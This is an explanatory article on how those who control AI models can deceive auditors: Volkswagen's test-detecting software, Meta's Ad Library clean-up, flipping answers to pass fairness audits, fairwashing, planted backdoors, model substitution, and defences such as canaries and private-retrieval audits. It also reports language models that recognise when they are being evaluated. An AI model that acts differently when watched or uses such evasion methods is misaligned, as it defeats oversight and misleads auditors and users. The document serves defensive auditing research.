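# Attacks by the party that controls an AI model

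## Who the attacker is and what testing from outside assumes

Most research on attacks on artificial intelligence (AI) models studies outsiders, such as people who send a model malicious inputs or slip bad examples into its training data. A smaller body of work studies attacks by the party that controls the model, which is the company or person that trains, owns or runs it, or resells access to it. The victims are the people who rely on the model and the auditors who check it. An auditor here is anyone who tests a model to check a claim about it, whether a regulator, a hired firm, a researcher or a customer. The problem is older than AI, and one of the best-documented cases involves diesel cars.

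### Volkswagen's emissions software

On 18 September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of selling cars with software that cheated on emissions tests. According to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the software detected when a car was being tested and turned on the full emissions controls only during the test. In normal driving some models emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal standard. About 590,000 cars sold in the United States had such software.

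The test made this possible because it followed a published schedule of speeds. Regulators put each car on a dynamometer, which holds the car still while its wheels turn, and ran it through the schedule. Publication kept the test fair, since any laboratory could repeat it, but it also meant that Volkswagen's engineers knew exactly what to look for. In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues took the engine-control software apart and found two components: a monitor that checked whether conditions ruled out a test, and a set of changes to the engine's behaviour that took effect once they did. The monitor compared the distance the car had covered over time with an upper and a lower curve for each of several known tests. Once the car had strayed outside every pair of curves, the software treated it as being on the road. Until then it treated the car as being tested, because mistaking a test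 for ordinary driving could have exposed the scheme, whereas the opposite mistake only reduced performance slightly.

The US Department of Justice set out the history in a statement of facts that Volkswagen admitted in its 2017 plea agreement. Around 2012, parts began to fail in customers' cars, and engineers suspected that the cautious default was keeping the cars in "dyno" mode too long on ordinary roads. They decided to start the cars in "street mode" instead and switch to dyno mode when the software recognised a test. To make recognition more reliable, they added a check on the steering wheel, which does not turn during a dynamometer test. Cars already on the road received the new function around 2014 in a software update that Volkswagen employees described to regulators and customers as an improvement.

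The scheme came to light after researchers at West Virginia University measured three cars on the road, outside the laboratory, and found that two of them emitted up to about 40 times the permitted amount. For more than a year afterwards, regulators asked Volkswagen increasingly specific questions, and its supervisors offered explanations and "fixes" while hiding the cause. The statement describes this as a strategy of concealment "while appearing to cooperate". The laboratory's instruments had worked correctly, but they had measured the cars in test mode.

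In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues apply the comparison directly to AI. An auditor sends questions to a company's model and computes a score from the answers the company returns. If the company knows the questions and the scoring rule, and the auditor cannot see the model, the company can prepare its answers. They use the term "audit manipulation" for changing the answers a regulator gets while leaving everyone else's unchanged.

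### Outside attackers and controlling parties

An outside attacker can send inputs or contribute data but cannot change the model or how a company serves it. The party that controls the model can rewrite its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. It can also leave the weights alone and alter the serving system, which is everything between the user and the weights.

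Research has concentrated on attackers from outside. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 120 studies of the security of language models sold as services in *From Models to Services*. They note that work on jailbreaks (inputs that talk a model out of its rules) assumes a malicious user and an honest provider (the company that offers the model and answers queries to it), while work on model theft treats the provider as the victim. About 44% of the studies dealt with whether the model keeps to its intended behaviour. Only 13% combined dealt with service integrity (whether customers get the model they paid for), availability and cost, or accountability. These percentages describe the papers they selected, not the whole field. But they included only a sample of the largest category and tried to cover the neglected ones fully, so the real imbalance is probably no smaller.

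The difference matters because defences built for one adversary can be useless against the other, as with data poisoning. Ordinarily, a company gathers training examples from many sources, an outsider plants bad ones among them, and the company tries to learn an accurate model anyway. It can inspect the data, discard suspicious examples and train again. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) describes what changes when the provider is the attacker, as part of an argument that even cryptographic certificates can mislead. The provider can corrupt every example, so the usual limit on the share of poisoned data disappears. It can also skip the data and set the weights by hand. Telling it to run a poisoning defence achieves little, since it can ignore the instruction. An auditor now has to do the defending, typically without seeing the data or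 the model, because both are trade secrets.

"The provider" can also mean several parties, and who trusts whom depends on how they divide the work. Often a single company trains, owns and hosts the model and sells access over the internet, so its customers trust that company for everything. A bank or a hospital may prefer to run the model on machines it controls. It then doesn't have to trust a separate host, but it still has to trust the trainer about what training put into the weights and the owner about which version it received.

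Other companies host models that somebody else trained. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) considers a customer who distrusts such a host and treats the original developer's service as a reliable reference. The host might run the advertised model, a degraded copy or a cheaper substitute, or switch among them from one query to the next. Resellers take a customer's query, claim to forward it to a well-known model and return an answer. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) considers an auditor who suspects the reseller and, again, trusts a reference service.

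An insider is an employee or contractor with permission to change the model or its surroundings. The company may be honest and still be the insider's victim. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes an employee who plants examples in the training set to give the model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs the employee knows. The employee deletes the examples after training, so anyone who later inspects the dataset won't find them.

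A user may also trust the provider in some respects but not others. *NanoZK* (2026), a scheme for proving which model produced an answer, assumes a user who is willing to let the provider read the query but does not trust its claims about which model ran or what the model returned. As with cars, responsibility can be hard to assign to one firm. Contag and colleagues found strong evidence that the supplier Bosch created the test-detecting code and that Volkswagen then enabled it.

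### What the controlling party can change

Some of the changes a provider can make are easy to overlook. Training usually feeds data to a model in small batches in random order. *Thinking Out of the (Black)-Box*, Godinot's draft doctoral thesis on deceptive providers, cites work showing that an adversary can plant behaviour just by choosing that order, so inspecting the dataset would not reveal the attack. A provider can also change the system prompt, a set of instructions that it places before every conversation and that users rarely see. *AEX* (2026) proposes digital signatures for the answers of hosted models. A malicious signer's signature proves only that it signed the answer, and *AEX* states that a valid signature does not prove the absence of hidden prompts, document retrieval or policy systems.

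| What the party can change | Who can usually change it | What the change can achieve | What the answers alone reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Trainer, insider | A backdoor, with the planted examples deleted afterwards, as in *Trusting What You Cannot See* | Nothing, unless a test input contains the trigger |
| Training randomness | Trainer, insider | Planted behaviour with an untouched dataset, as Godinot notes | Nothing, unless a test input brings the behaviour out |
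| Weights | Trainer, owner, host, insider | A behaviour written in directly, or a cheaper copy | Perhaps a statistical difference from a trusted copy, if the auditor has one |
| System prompt | Owner, host, reseller, insider | New instructions without any retraining | Changed behaviour, with the cause out of sight |
| Filters and routing | Owner, host, reseller, insider | Good answers for suspected auditors and a different system for everyone else | A clean result |
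| Individual answers | Owner, host, reseller, insider | Edited or canned replies for one customer or one subject | Nothing, unless the auditor asks as that customer or on that subject |
| Evidence handed to the auditor | Owner, host, insider | Flattering selections of data, or missing records; Volkswagen pleaded guilty to obstruction for destroying documents, according to the US Department of Justice | Nothing, without a second source |
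| The system after the audit | Anyone with write access | A different model behind an old certificate | Nothing, until someone tests again |

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* acknowledges that testing answers alone cannot show whether a discrepancy comes from a substituted model, retrieval, tool use or some other change in the serving system. An auditor may therefore be confident that two services differ without knowing whether anyone swapped the model.

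### Levels of access

How much an auditor can find out depends partly on what the provider lets the auditor see. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, whose title states their conclusion, distinguish the following kinds of access:

- Input-output access, also called black-box access, lets the auditor choose inputs, send them and study the outputs.
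- Grey-box access adds some internal information, for instance the probabilities the model assigned to possible next words, or the activity of some of its internal units.
- White-box access opens the whole model: weights, internal computations, and the ability to train it further to see what emerges.
- "Outside-the-box" access covers the surroundings of the model, such as source code, documentation, training data, deployment details and the developer's own test results. It can include technical assistance, which in practice means time with the developer's staff.

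Outside-the-box access isn't on the same scale as the other three, because an auditor could have all of a model's weights and know nothing about how the company collected its data, or could read all the documentation without ever running a query.

The car case had versions of nearly all of these. The dynamometer test was input-output testing, and Contag and colleagues judge it nearly impossible to discover such software that way. For their own analysis they had close to white-box access to the software, though not to the whole car. Their automated search of 924 software images found the device in 406 of them, taking under two minutes per image on average. They also used outside-the-box material, working out what the code did with the help of Bosch technical documents that car-tuning enthusiasts had been trading online. Staff knew about the device, and when engineers objected to it in 2006,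 a supervisor told them to proceed and, in substance, not to get caught.

Documents, though, are only as reliable as the party that supplies them. The law required Volkswagen to describe every device that altered the emissions controls. Its employees explained the technology to regulators in detail but left out such a device. Full access to an AI system is not enough on its own either. Godinot asks how an auditor with complete access would know that the system they were shown was not a sandbox, a copy set up for the audit.

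### Four assumptions of input-output testing

When an auditor sends queries, scores the answers and draws a conclusion about what users will experience, the inference depends on four assumptions:

1. The system under test is the system that users get.
2. The provider treats the auditor like any other user.
3. The test inputs cover the behaviour that matters.
4. Nothing relevant changes after the test.

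With a cooperative provider these are mostly practical matters. With a hostile one, each is a point of attack.

**The tested system is the deployed one.** *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on what access auditors need, comes close to treating this assumption as a fact about software. It says that people involved in hiring can misreport how they would judge an applicant, whereas the results of input-output audits of AI are "guaranteed to be faithful to how the AI system would behave in practice". This is true when the auditor independently runs the same model that users receive, but not necessarily when queries pass through the provider's computers, because the provider chooses which system answers them. (The paper does list resistance to manipulation among the further concerns an auditor may have.) Under Godinot's definition, an audit is free of manipulation only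 if *h*<sub>auditor</sub>(*x*), the answer the auditor sees on input *x*, equals *h*<sub>user</sub>(*x*), the answer a user sees, for every possible *x*.

Differences between what auditors see and what users see need not involve bad faith. Researchers found that some videos on TikTok's website were missing from the separate interface the company offers for research. Godinot cites this example but makes no claim about the company's intentions. Auditors who rely on such an interface are studying the data it returns, which may not match the website.

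**Testing from outside assumes that the auditor gets the same treatment as everyone else.** A provider can break this assumption by responding differently depending on who seems to be asking, even if everyone uses the same public service. Godinot lists questions from public test sets, known internet addresses and unusual patterns of queries among the signs that can reveal an auditor. *One Token Is Enough* describes three types of dishonest provider, ranked by how much effort they put into avoiding detection. An oblivious provider substitutes a cheaper model and never looks at the traffic. A filtering provider recognises known audit questions and sends them to the genuine model. An emulating provider tries to imitate the genuine model's answers on any question of the relevant type. New, ordinary-looking questions help against filtering but much less against good imitation.

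Some auditing schemes assume that the server cannot distinguish the auditor's requests from a normal user's. *IMMACULATE* (2026), which uses cryptographic methods to check a sample of a provider's computations, is one example. This assumption is reasonable if auditors can hide among paying customers, but it fits poorly when an official inspection uses a dedicated account.

A model that recognises tests by itself is a separate problem. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, found that twelve language models could tell transcripts of tests from those of real use well above chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. In such cases the developer may be as misled as the auditor, whereas a controlling party that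 manipulates an audit deliberately arranges for behaviour in the audit to differ from behaviour in real use, and can do so even if the model can't recognise tests.

**The inputs cover the behaviour that matters.** Language models accept far more possible inputs than anyone could try, so every test is a sample. Suppose a model fails on a randomly drawn input with probability *p*, and an auditor who would recognise any failure sends *n* independent queries. Each query misses the problem with probability 1 − *p*, so the chance of seeing no failure at all is

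(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If a failure occurs once in 1,000 queries on average, a test of 3,000 queries has a 0.999<sup>3,000</sup>, or about 5%, chance of missing it. If it occurs once in a million, even a test of 10,000 queries will miss it about 99% of the time. An auditor needs roughly 3/*p* queries to reduce the chance of a miss to 5%, where *p* is the probability of failure per query, so detecting the one-in-a-million failure with that reliability takes about three million queries. A service that answers ten million queries a day would still produce that failure about ten times daily.

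These figures overstate the auditor's chances, because they take *p* to be the same for the auditor and for whoever exploits the failure. That may be a fair approximation when the attacker is an outsider hunting for accidental flaws, but a party that plants a flaw chooses where to put it. Suppose the trigger is a random string of twelve letters. There are about 95 quadrillion such strings, so an auditor who somehow knew the format and guessed 10,000 of them would succeed about once in ten trillion attempts, while the party that planted the flaw would succeed every time. Fraud meant to save money is much easier to catch, since it has to happen often to be worth doing. *IMMACULATE* assumes a server that misbehaves on at least 10% of queries, and at that rate thirty randomly chosen queries would miss the misbehaviour only about 4% of the time.

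Volkswagen's engineers exploited the tests' limited coverage as well as the software's ability to recognize a test. The official speed schedules were a narrow sample of driving and included no steering, so the car could run in a different mode under any other conditions.

**Testing from outside assumes that the system doesn't change after the audit.** An audit describes a system only as it was when tested, and providers routinely retrain on newer data, cut running costs and adjust filters. A deceptive provider can hide a change among these routine ones, as Volkswagen did when it presented a better test detector as an improvement to customers' cars. Repeating the audit helps only if the questions are new. In one of the settings Godinot analyses, the provider may replace the audited model with any other model from a declared family, provided it gives the same answers on the inputs the auditor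 used. An auditor who repeats the old questions will then get the same answers, even if the model now responds differently to other inputs.

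## Answers prepared for the regulator: Meta's ad library and fairness audits

Volkswagen could prepare for its test because regulators had published it, but Meta had to work out what its regulators would look for. According to internal documents that Reuters reviewed, Meta's staff did this by studying searches in the company's public ad database. The case didn't involve an audit of an AI model, but the same method would work in any audit whose questions the provider can predict.

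### Scam advertisements in Japan

In 2024 Japanese regulators were unhappy about scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, including fraudulent investment schemes and fake celebrity endorsements made with AI. Meta, which owns both platforms, feared that Japan would force it to verify every advertiser's identity. It estimated that doing this worldwide would cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of its revenue in lost business. Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported this on 31 December 2025, and his story is among the prize-winning work listed in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*.

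Meta opened its Ad Library in 2018 as a transparency measure. Anyone can search it by keyword to see which ads run on Meta's platforms, and the company's staff noticed that Japanese regulators were using such searches as a simple test of how well it dealt with scams. The staff identified the keywords and celebrity names people in Japan most often used to find scam ads. They then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted ads that looked fraudulent from both the library and the platforms. Their stated aim was to make such ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Within a few months, a week of these searches found fewer than 100 scam ads, with none in the last four days. A prominent legislator said that fraudulent ads were decreasing. Japan did not impose the verification rule, but Reuters did not establish that the clean-up was the reason, and the responsible ministry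 declined to comment.

Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, cite the case as a warning and write that Meta monitored the regulators' own keywords. Reuters' account differs slightly, saying that staff used the most popular searches of Japanese users in general. The full story, carried by Interaksyon as *Meta created 'playbook' to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026), adds that Meta later built keyword lists for other countries, "meant to mimic what regulators may search for". If Meta was guessing what regulators would search for, regulators could not have protected themselves by searching anonymously.

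An example with invented numbers shows why the library then gave a false picture. Suppose 10,000 scam ads are running and the popular search terms match 500 of them. Deleting those 500 brings the regulators' count down to zero, but users still face the other 9,500. This would not be audit manipulation in the strict sense, because the ads really had been deleted and anyone who typed in the regulators' keywords saw the same clean page. The regulators mistakenly judged the ads they hadn't searched for by the ones they had, and Meta's staff had worked to make that judgement favourable.

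Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, told Reuters that removing scam ads from the library wasn't misleading, because Meta removed them from its platforms too. He argued that fewer scam ads in the library means fewer on the platform, and said user reports of scams had fallen by half in a year. The removals probably did protect some users, and Meta ran a wider enforcement drive in Japan at the same time. But a falling count in the library isn't good evidence about the platform if the company chose which ads to delete by looking at what people search for. User reports are better evidence because users report the ads they actually see, but this figure comes from Meta and isn't specific to Japan.

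Meta then changed the library itself. Searches showed only active ads by default, which left out ads that Meta had already blocked. Staff also made Meta's systems rerun their enforcement checks on every ad that a new search found, so that a regulator's search could trigger a clean-up of the results. Managers proposed removing keyword search but dropped the idea because they feared how regulators would react.

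Taiwan ordered platforms to verify all advertisers instead of relying on a search. This check applies to every ad, including those no regulator would think to look for. According to Meta's staff, Taiwan threatened a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam ad, and Meta complied. Taiwan's digital ministry credits its stricter regulations with a 96% fall in the rate of investment scam ads. In Meta's own tests, verification in Taiwan and Singapore immediately reduced scam ads by at most 29%. The two figures measure different things, and Taiwan had taken other steps too. Meta also found that its systems showed many of the blocked ads to users in other countries.

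Two lawsuits from 2026 describe the Japanese episode. Santa Clara County in California, in its *Complaint for Violations of the False Advertising Law* (2026), alleges that the deletions did not meaningfully change how common scam ads were, because Meta did not stop the advertisers from posting new ones. The county's passage on the subject repeats details that Reuters had already reported. The Consumer Federation of America goes further, alleging that Meta cleaned up the results regulators saw and left other users' results unchanged, according to PPC Land's *Consumer group sues Meta over scam ads that fund billions in revenue*. That would be audit manipulation in the strict sense, but it conflicts with Reuters' account, in which the ads disappeared for everyone.

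On 7 August 2026 several Japanese government agencies asked Meta, Google, LINE Yahoo, TikTok and X to verify advertisers' identities, as Meta had feared, though they did not make it compulsory. The Digital Agency's *Request to Strengthen Measures against Impersonation Scam Ads on Social Media* (2026) gave the companies until 16 October to describe their methods, and until 16 March 2027 to report how many checks they made, how many ads they turned down or deleted, and what prompted each deletion. These numbers should be more informative than a keyword search, but the companies will compile them. The number of frauds that victims report is harder for a platform to influence, though many things besides advertising affect it. Reported investment scams on social media fell to 483 in September, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *Ministry Questions Five Major Firms on Impersonation Scam Ads* (2026).

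On 3 December, the European Commission accused Meta of failing to assess and reduce the risk of scam ads, in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). It could fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Meta "firmly" rejected the findings and pointed to 159 million ads it had taken down in a year, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026). The Commission's announcement does not mention the Ad Library clean-up. Its investigators used Meta's replies to formal requests, outside evidence and complaints passed on by national regulators, so their case does not depend on search results from the library.

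### How few answers a provider has to change

Researchers can't easily calculate how much Meta's deletions distorted what regulators saw, because nobody outside the company knows how many scam ads remained. They can get exact results for a simpler case, a fairness audit of a model that answers only yes or no.

Suppose a bank uses such a model to decide on loans, and an auditor wants to know whether it treats men and women alike. One common measure is the demographic parity gap, the difference between the two groups' rates of positive answers:

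*d* = P(*h*(*X*) = 1 | *A*(*X*) = 1) − P(*h*(*X*) = 1 | *A*(*X*) = 0).

Here *X* is a randomly chosen applicant, *h*(*X*) is the model's answer (1 for yes, 0 for no), and *A*(*X*) is the applicant's group. The measure ignores whether one group's applicants are better qualified, a frequent objection, but Godinot and colleagues show that their results also hold for measures that account for qualifications. The auditor sends in a set of applicants, computes the gap from the model's answers, and passes the bank if the gap in either direction is no larger than a tolerance *ε*.

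In a hypothetical audit of 200 men and 200 women, the bank passes if the two groups' approval rates differ by no more than 0.10. Its model approves 120 men (60%) and 98 women (49%), a gap of 0.11, so the bank should fail. If the bank changes its answers for two of the rejected women from no to yes, the women's rate rises to 50%, the gap shrinks to 0.10, and the bank passes. It doesn't have to retrain the model or treat any real customer differently.

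The general rule follows from how much one changed answer, or flip, can do. Flipping an answer in a group of *n*<sub>a</sub> people moves that group's approval rate by 1/*n*<sub>a</sub> and leaves the other group's rate alone. A flip therefore does most in the smaller group, where it moves the gap by 1/*n*<sub>min</sub>, with *n*<sub>min</sub> the size of that group. To bring a true gap of *d* down to the tolerance, the provider has to remove |*d*| − *ε*, which takes at least

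⌈(|*d*| − *ε*) *n*<sub>min</sub>⌉

flips. The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. Godinot and colleagues prove this as a minimum, and a provider can actually achieve it unless the tolerance is almost zero. If the smaller group is the disadvantaged one, it has at least |*d*| *n*<sub>min</sub> rejections to turn into approvals, and if it is the favoured one, it has at least that many approvals to withdraw.

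With 400 queries split evenly between two groups, hiding an excess of 0.01 takes 0.01 × 200 = 2 flips. This example, from Godinot and colleagues, makes audits look slightly worse than they are, because chance alone typically shifts the measured gap by about 0.05 in samples of this size, so even an honest audit could not have established an excess of 0.01. An excess of 0.10 is a more realistic target for the auditor, and hiding it takes 20 flips. The provider needs far fewer flips when the groups are uneven. If only 40 of the 400 applicants belong to the smaller group, four flips hide the same 0.10.

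### Canaries

An auditor can catch flips by including queries for which they already know what answers the deployed model gives to ordinary users. Godinot and colleagues call these queries canaries. The auditor might collect these answers by crowdsourcing or by querying the provider's public service before the audit. If the provider's official answer to a canary differs from the known one, the provider has changed something.

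Let *m* be the number of flipped answers among *n* queries, and *k* the number of canaries. Let *q* be the probability that a canary looks to the provider like any other query. A given canary then exposes the manipulation with probability *qm*/*n*, and the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − *qm*/*n*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

With 400 queries and 20 perfectly disguised canaries (*q* = 1), an auditor catches two flips about 9.5% of the time and twenty flips about 64% of the time. If the provider recognises one canary in five, the chance of catching twenty flips falls to about 56%. More canaries help, but to catch two flips with 95% probability, an auditor would need to know about 310 of the 400 answers in advance, and would then have little need to query the provider.

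In practice *q* may be low, because a provider that logs its traffic can look up every query the auditor sent to the public service and answer those queries truthfully. A mismatch also isn't always proof of cheating, since an honest provider may have updated its model between the first query and the audit. The auditor needs either a fixed version of the model or some allowance for ordinary change.

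### Fairwashing and manipulation-proof audits

A company can also make an unfair model look fair without changing its answers, by falsifying the explanation of how it works. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) called this "fairwashing". The company gives the auditor a short list of rules that supposedly explains its complicated model. Many different lists will agree with the model on most applicants, and the company searches among them for one that looks fair. That list can closely match the model overall and still leave out the cases in which the model discriminates.

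*Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara, 2020) showed that a company can do something similar with data by publishing a selected sample of its past decisions as evidence of fairness. Say a bank approved 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. It can publish the genuine files of 50 men and 50 women, with 25 approvals in each group, so that the approval rates in the published data are equal. The paper's method also keeps the sample close to the full population in other respects, so an auditor who compares the two has trouble noticing the selection.

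An auditor who chooses the queries avoids both tricks, but the provider may still switch models after the audit. Yan and Zhang (2022) addressed this in *Active Fairness Auditing* with a manipulation-proof audit. As in Godinot's setting, the provider may switch only to models in a known family that give the same answers to the auditor's queries. The audit is manipulation-proof if all these models have nearly the same parity gap.

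This can work very well for simple models. If a bank approves everyone whose credit score exceeds some threshold, and there are 1,000 possible scores, an auditor can find the threshold with about ten questions by halving the range each time. The bank then can't switch to a different threshold without contradicting its answers. Asking about ten random scores would leave the bank many more thresholds to choose from.

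But modern models are rarely that simple. *Under Manipulations, Are Some AI Models Harder to Audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) proves that if the provider's models can fit any data, no strategy for choosing queries does better than random sampling. Suppose there are 5,000 men and 5,000 women, and the auditor asks about 200 of each. If the provider has a model for every possible pattern of answers, these 400 answers imply nothing about the remaining 9,600 people. The provider could switch to a model that approves all the remaining men and none of the remaining women, or the reverse. The gap between the two groups' approval rates can therefore vary by 1.92, out of a maximum possible range of 2 (from −1 to 1). That would be true whichever 200 men and 200 women the auditor asked about.

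Real model families are more flexible than a single threshold but not completely unconstrained. The 2024 paper relates the room for manipulation to a standard measure of how well a model family can fit random labels. Its experiments confirmed that high-capacity models, which are common in practice, are particularly hard to audit robustly. Choosing audit questions cleverly therefore doesn't offer much protection against the providers that auditors are most likely to meet.

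Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tried giving the auditor some knowledge of the world. Suppose the auditor has records of who repaid their loans and who didn't. A bank's real model should predict these outcomes reasonably well. Flipping answers to look fair will usually make the predictions worse, so the auditor can become suspicious when the answers are too inaccurate for a model anyone would use. Unlike canaries, this check doesn't require the auditor to know what the deployed model answered.

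The records have to be private. If the auditor uses a public dataset, the provider can look for answers that are both fair and accurate on it, and the paper shows that this easily fools the auditor. Even with private records, the provider could change a few answers without being detected, because unmanipulated models also make mistakes. In one of Godinot and colleagues' experiments with credit-card data, such a model was right about 82% of the time. It would get roughly 72 of 400 applicants wrong, give or take about eight by chance, so two additional errors would not stand out.

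### Hiding which answers the auditor reads

In all of these audits, the provider can see the questions. R²esPIR, a 2026 protocol from Godinot and colleagues, hides the audit questions among a larger number of other questions. It assumes that a regulator can compel the provider to take part.

1. The provider and the auditor agree on a large candidate set of inputs, for example 2,000 loan applications. Either side can propose the set, and the other can ask for additions or deletions.
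2. The provider runs its model on every candidate and stores the answers in a table. It sends the auditor a short cryptographic digest, which binds it to the contents of the table without revealing them.
3. The auditor secretly picks a random sample, say 400 of the 2,000, and includes some canaries.
4. The auditor reads the answers for that sample through private information retrieval, a technique for looking up an entry in a database without letting the database's owner know which entry it was.
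5. The auditor computes the gap, checks the canaries and decides.

Private information retrieval lets the auditor read a column of the provider's table without revealing which one. The table is a grid of numbers. To read something in column 7, the auditor prepares a list with a 1 in seventh place and 0 everywhere else, encrypts each number separately and sends the list to the provider. The provider can't tell an encrypted 1 from an encrypted 0, but it can still do arithmetic on the encrypted numbers. It multiplies each column by the matching encrypted number and adds up the results. The columns multiplied by 0 drop out, leaving an encrypted copy of column 7 that only the auditor can decrypt. Because the provider does the same work on every column, it doesn't learn which one the auditor wanted. The version used here also lets the auditor verify that the reply came from the table behind the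 digest, so the provider can't change its answers partway through.

The scheme Godinot and colleagues describe seems to let the auditor learn more than the answers in the sample, though they write that it does not. The reply covers a whole column, and ordinary private information retrieval hides what the auditor chose to read but does not stop the auditor from learning other parts of the database. A provider worried about a curious auditor learning its trade secrets would need an additional safeguard.

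After setup, retrieval from a table of 128 kibibytes, which has room for about a million yes-or-no answers at one bit each, took about a millisecond and used about 8 kibibytes of traffic. With a table of 8 gibibytes, it took 3.6 seconds. Agreeing on the candidate set and running the model on all of it, instead of just the sample, is likely to take more work than the retrieval.

The protocol's guarantee is easy to misread. A provider that doesn't know the sample has to make the whole candidate set look fair, with something to spare in case the random sample turns out worse than the set as a whole. Godinot and colleagues prove that a provider passes with probability at least 1 − *δ* if it flips

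⌈(|*d*<sub>C</sub>| − *ε* + *γ*) *N*<sub>min</sub>⌉ answers, where *γ* = √(2 ln(4/*δ*) / *n*<sub>min</sub>).

In this formula, *d*<sub>C</sub> is the true gap on the candidate set, *N*<sub>min</sub> is the size of the smaller group in that set, *n*<sub>min</sub> is its size in the sample, and *γ* is the safety margin. The paper presents the result as the number of flips that the protocol forces on a cheating provider. The proof shows only that this many flips are enough, so a provider may need fewer.

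The protocol also increases the number of answers the provider must flip much more than the chance of catching it. Suppose the true gap is 0.20 and the tolerance is 0.10, with equal groups. If the provider knows the 400 questions, it has to flip 20 answers, or 5%, to bring the gap down to the tolerance. If it knows only the 2,000 candidates, it has to flip 100, again 5%. The chance that canaries catch the provider depends on the share of answers that are false, so this fivefold increase alone doesn't make detection likelier. Detection becomes likelier if the provider adds a safety margin. With 100 flips it would pass only about half the time, because the random sample is about as likely to overstate the gap as to understate it. If it removes the whole gap, it flips 200 answers, or 10%, and 20 perfect canaries catch it about 88% of the time instead of 64%.

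The experiments show the same pattern. Godinot and colleagues trained models on credit-card records, data from COMPAS (a tool that US courts have used to predict reoffending) and HateDay, a collection of Twitter posts labelled for hate speech. In each case a simulated provider tried to hide half its gap, and the canaries went unrecognised 80% of the time. The table gives four of the seven settings.

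| Data and protected attribute | Flips when the provider knows the questions | Flips under the protocol | Detection by 50 canaries, known questions | Detection by 50 canaries, protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 39 of 1,389 | 156 of 2,778 | 68% | 90% |
| COMPAS, gender | 20 of 1,389 | 79 of 2,778 | 44% | 68% |
| Credit cards, gender | 38 of 6,750 | 152 of 13,500 | 20% | 36% |
| HateDay, language | 7 of 18,225 | 26 of 36,450 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

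These detection rates are probably too favourable to the auditor. By the paper's own formula, the safety margin is larger than the tolerance in all seven settings, so no number of flips can satisfy the condition. The reported figures are instead for a provider that completely removes its gap on the candidate set. This takes about twice the share of flips needed to reach the tolerance, which was half the gap. A provider aiming for an 80% chance of passing, the target in these experiments, would need fewer flips. In the COMPAS race setting, a standard normal approximation gives a safety margin of about 0.02, compared with 0.11 from the formula. About 94 flips would then be enough, and 50 canaries would catch them about 75% of the time, a modest improvement on 68%.

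The protocol does badly when one group is small. In HateDay, the smaller group made up about 8% of the candidates and the gap was tiny, so the provider could hide it with 26 false answers among more than 36,000. Godinot and colleagues recommend sampling the groups in fixed proportions to avoid severe imbalance. They also suggest that the auditor ask the provider to label the smaller group first. The provider might then have to make its last corrections in the larger group, where each flipped label changes the gap less, although asking in stages could reveal information to the provider.

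A more basic limitation is that the cryptography proves only that the answers came from the table, and doesn't prove that the table came from the model customers use. A provider could fill the table with the answers of a different model built to look fair, and the auditor could notice only through the canaries. The protocol therefore depends on canaries that the provider can't recognise, and hiding the sample doesn't supply them. The candidate set also has to resemble the cases the model handles in real use, because the provider knows everything in the set and can treat other cases differently.

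In the Japanese case, hiding the regulators' searches would not have been enough, since Meta's staff could guess the popular keywords without seeing who typed them. A random sample of all ads shown in Japan would have been harder to prepare for. Meta could have made that sample look clean only by removing scam ads throughout the country, as the regulators wanted, or by leaving them out of the list the regulators sampled from. To rule out omissions, the regulators would have needed their own record of ads that users had seen, which would have served the same purpose as canaries.

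Godinot and colleagues discuss a stronger design in which the auditor sends encrypted inputs and the provider runs a model it has committed to on them without being able to read them. Auditors could then send any input, and the provider would have no candidate set to study in advance. But running a model on encrypted data is slow and often requires changing the model, so Godinot and colleagues regard the fixed candidate set as a practical compromise. Zero-knowledge proofs, which let a provider prove a statement about its model without revealing the model, are another option, but they can also require a lot of computation.

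## Services that sell one model and serve another

Customers who buy access to a language model over the internet usually can't order the provider to take part in an audit, as a regulator can. They choose a model by name, pay by the token (a word or piece of a word) and get text back. Nothing in the text proves which model produced it. Researchers call it model substitution when a provider serves a different model, or a cheaper version of the advertised one, under the advertised name.

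### Why a provider would switch models

The most obvious reason to swap models is cost, since a host that charges for a large model and runs a smaller one keeps the savings. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Llama-3.1-405B, an open-weight model whose developer publishes its 405 billion weights. At 16 bits each, the weights fill about 810 gigabytes of memory, so a host needs many expensive processors just to hold them. The version with 70 billion weights needs about 140 gigabytes.

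The host can also keep the right model but store its weights less precisely, which engineers call quantization. At 8 bits per weight, the large model needs only 405 gigabytes. Its answers change slightly, usually not in a way a customer would notice. The host could also substitute a fine-tuned variant, which someone has trained further on extra data, or a model from another developer. A host may switch models for reasons other than profit, such as sending a query to a less busy variant when the requested model is overloaded. A customer who doesn't know about the switch may still draw wrong conclusions from the answers.

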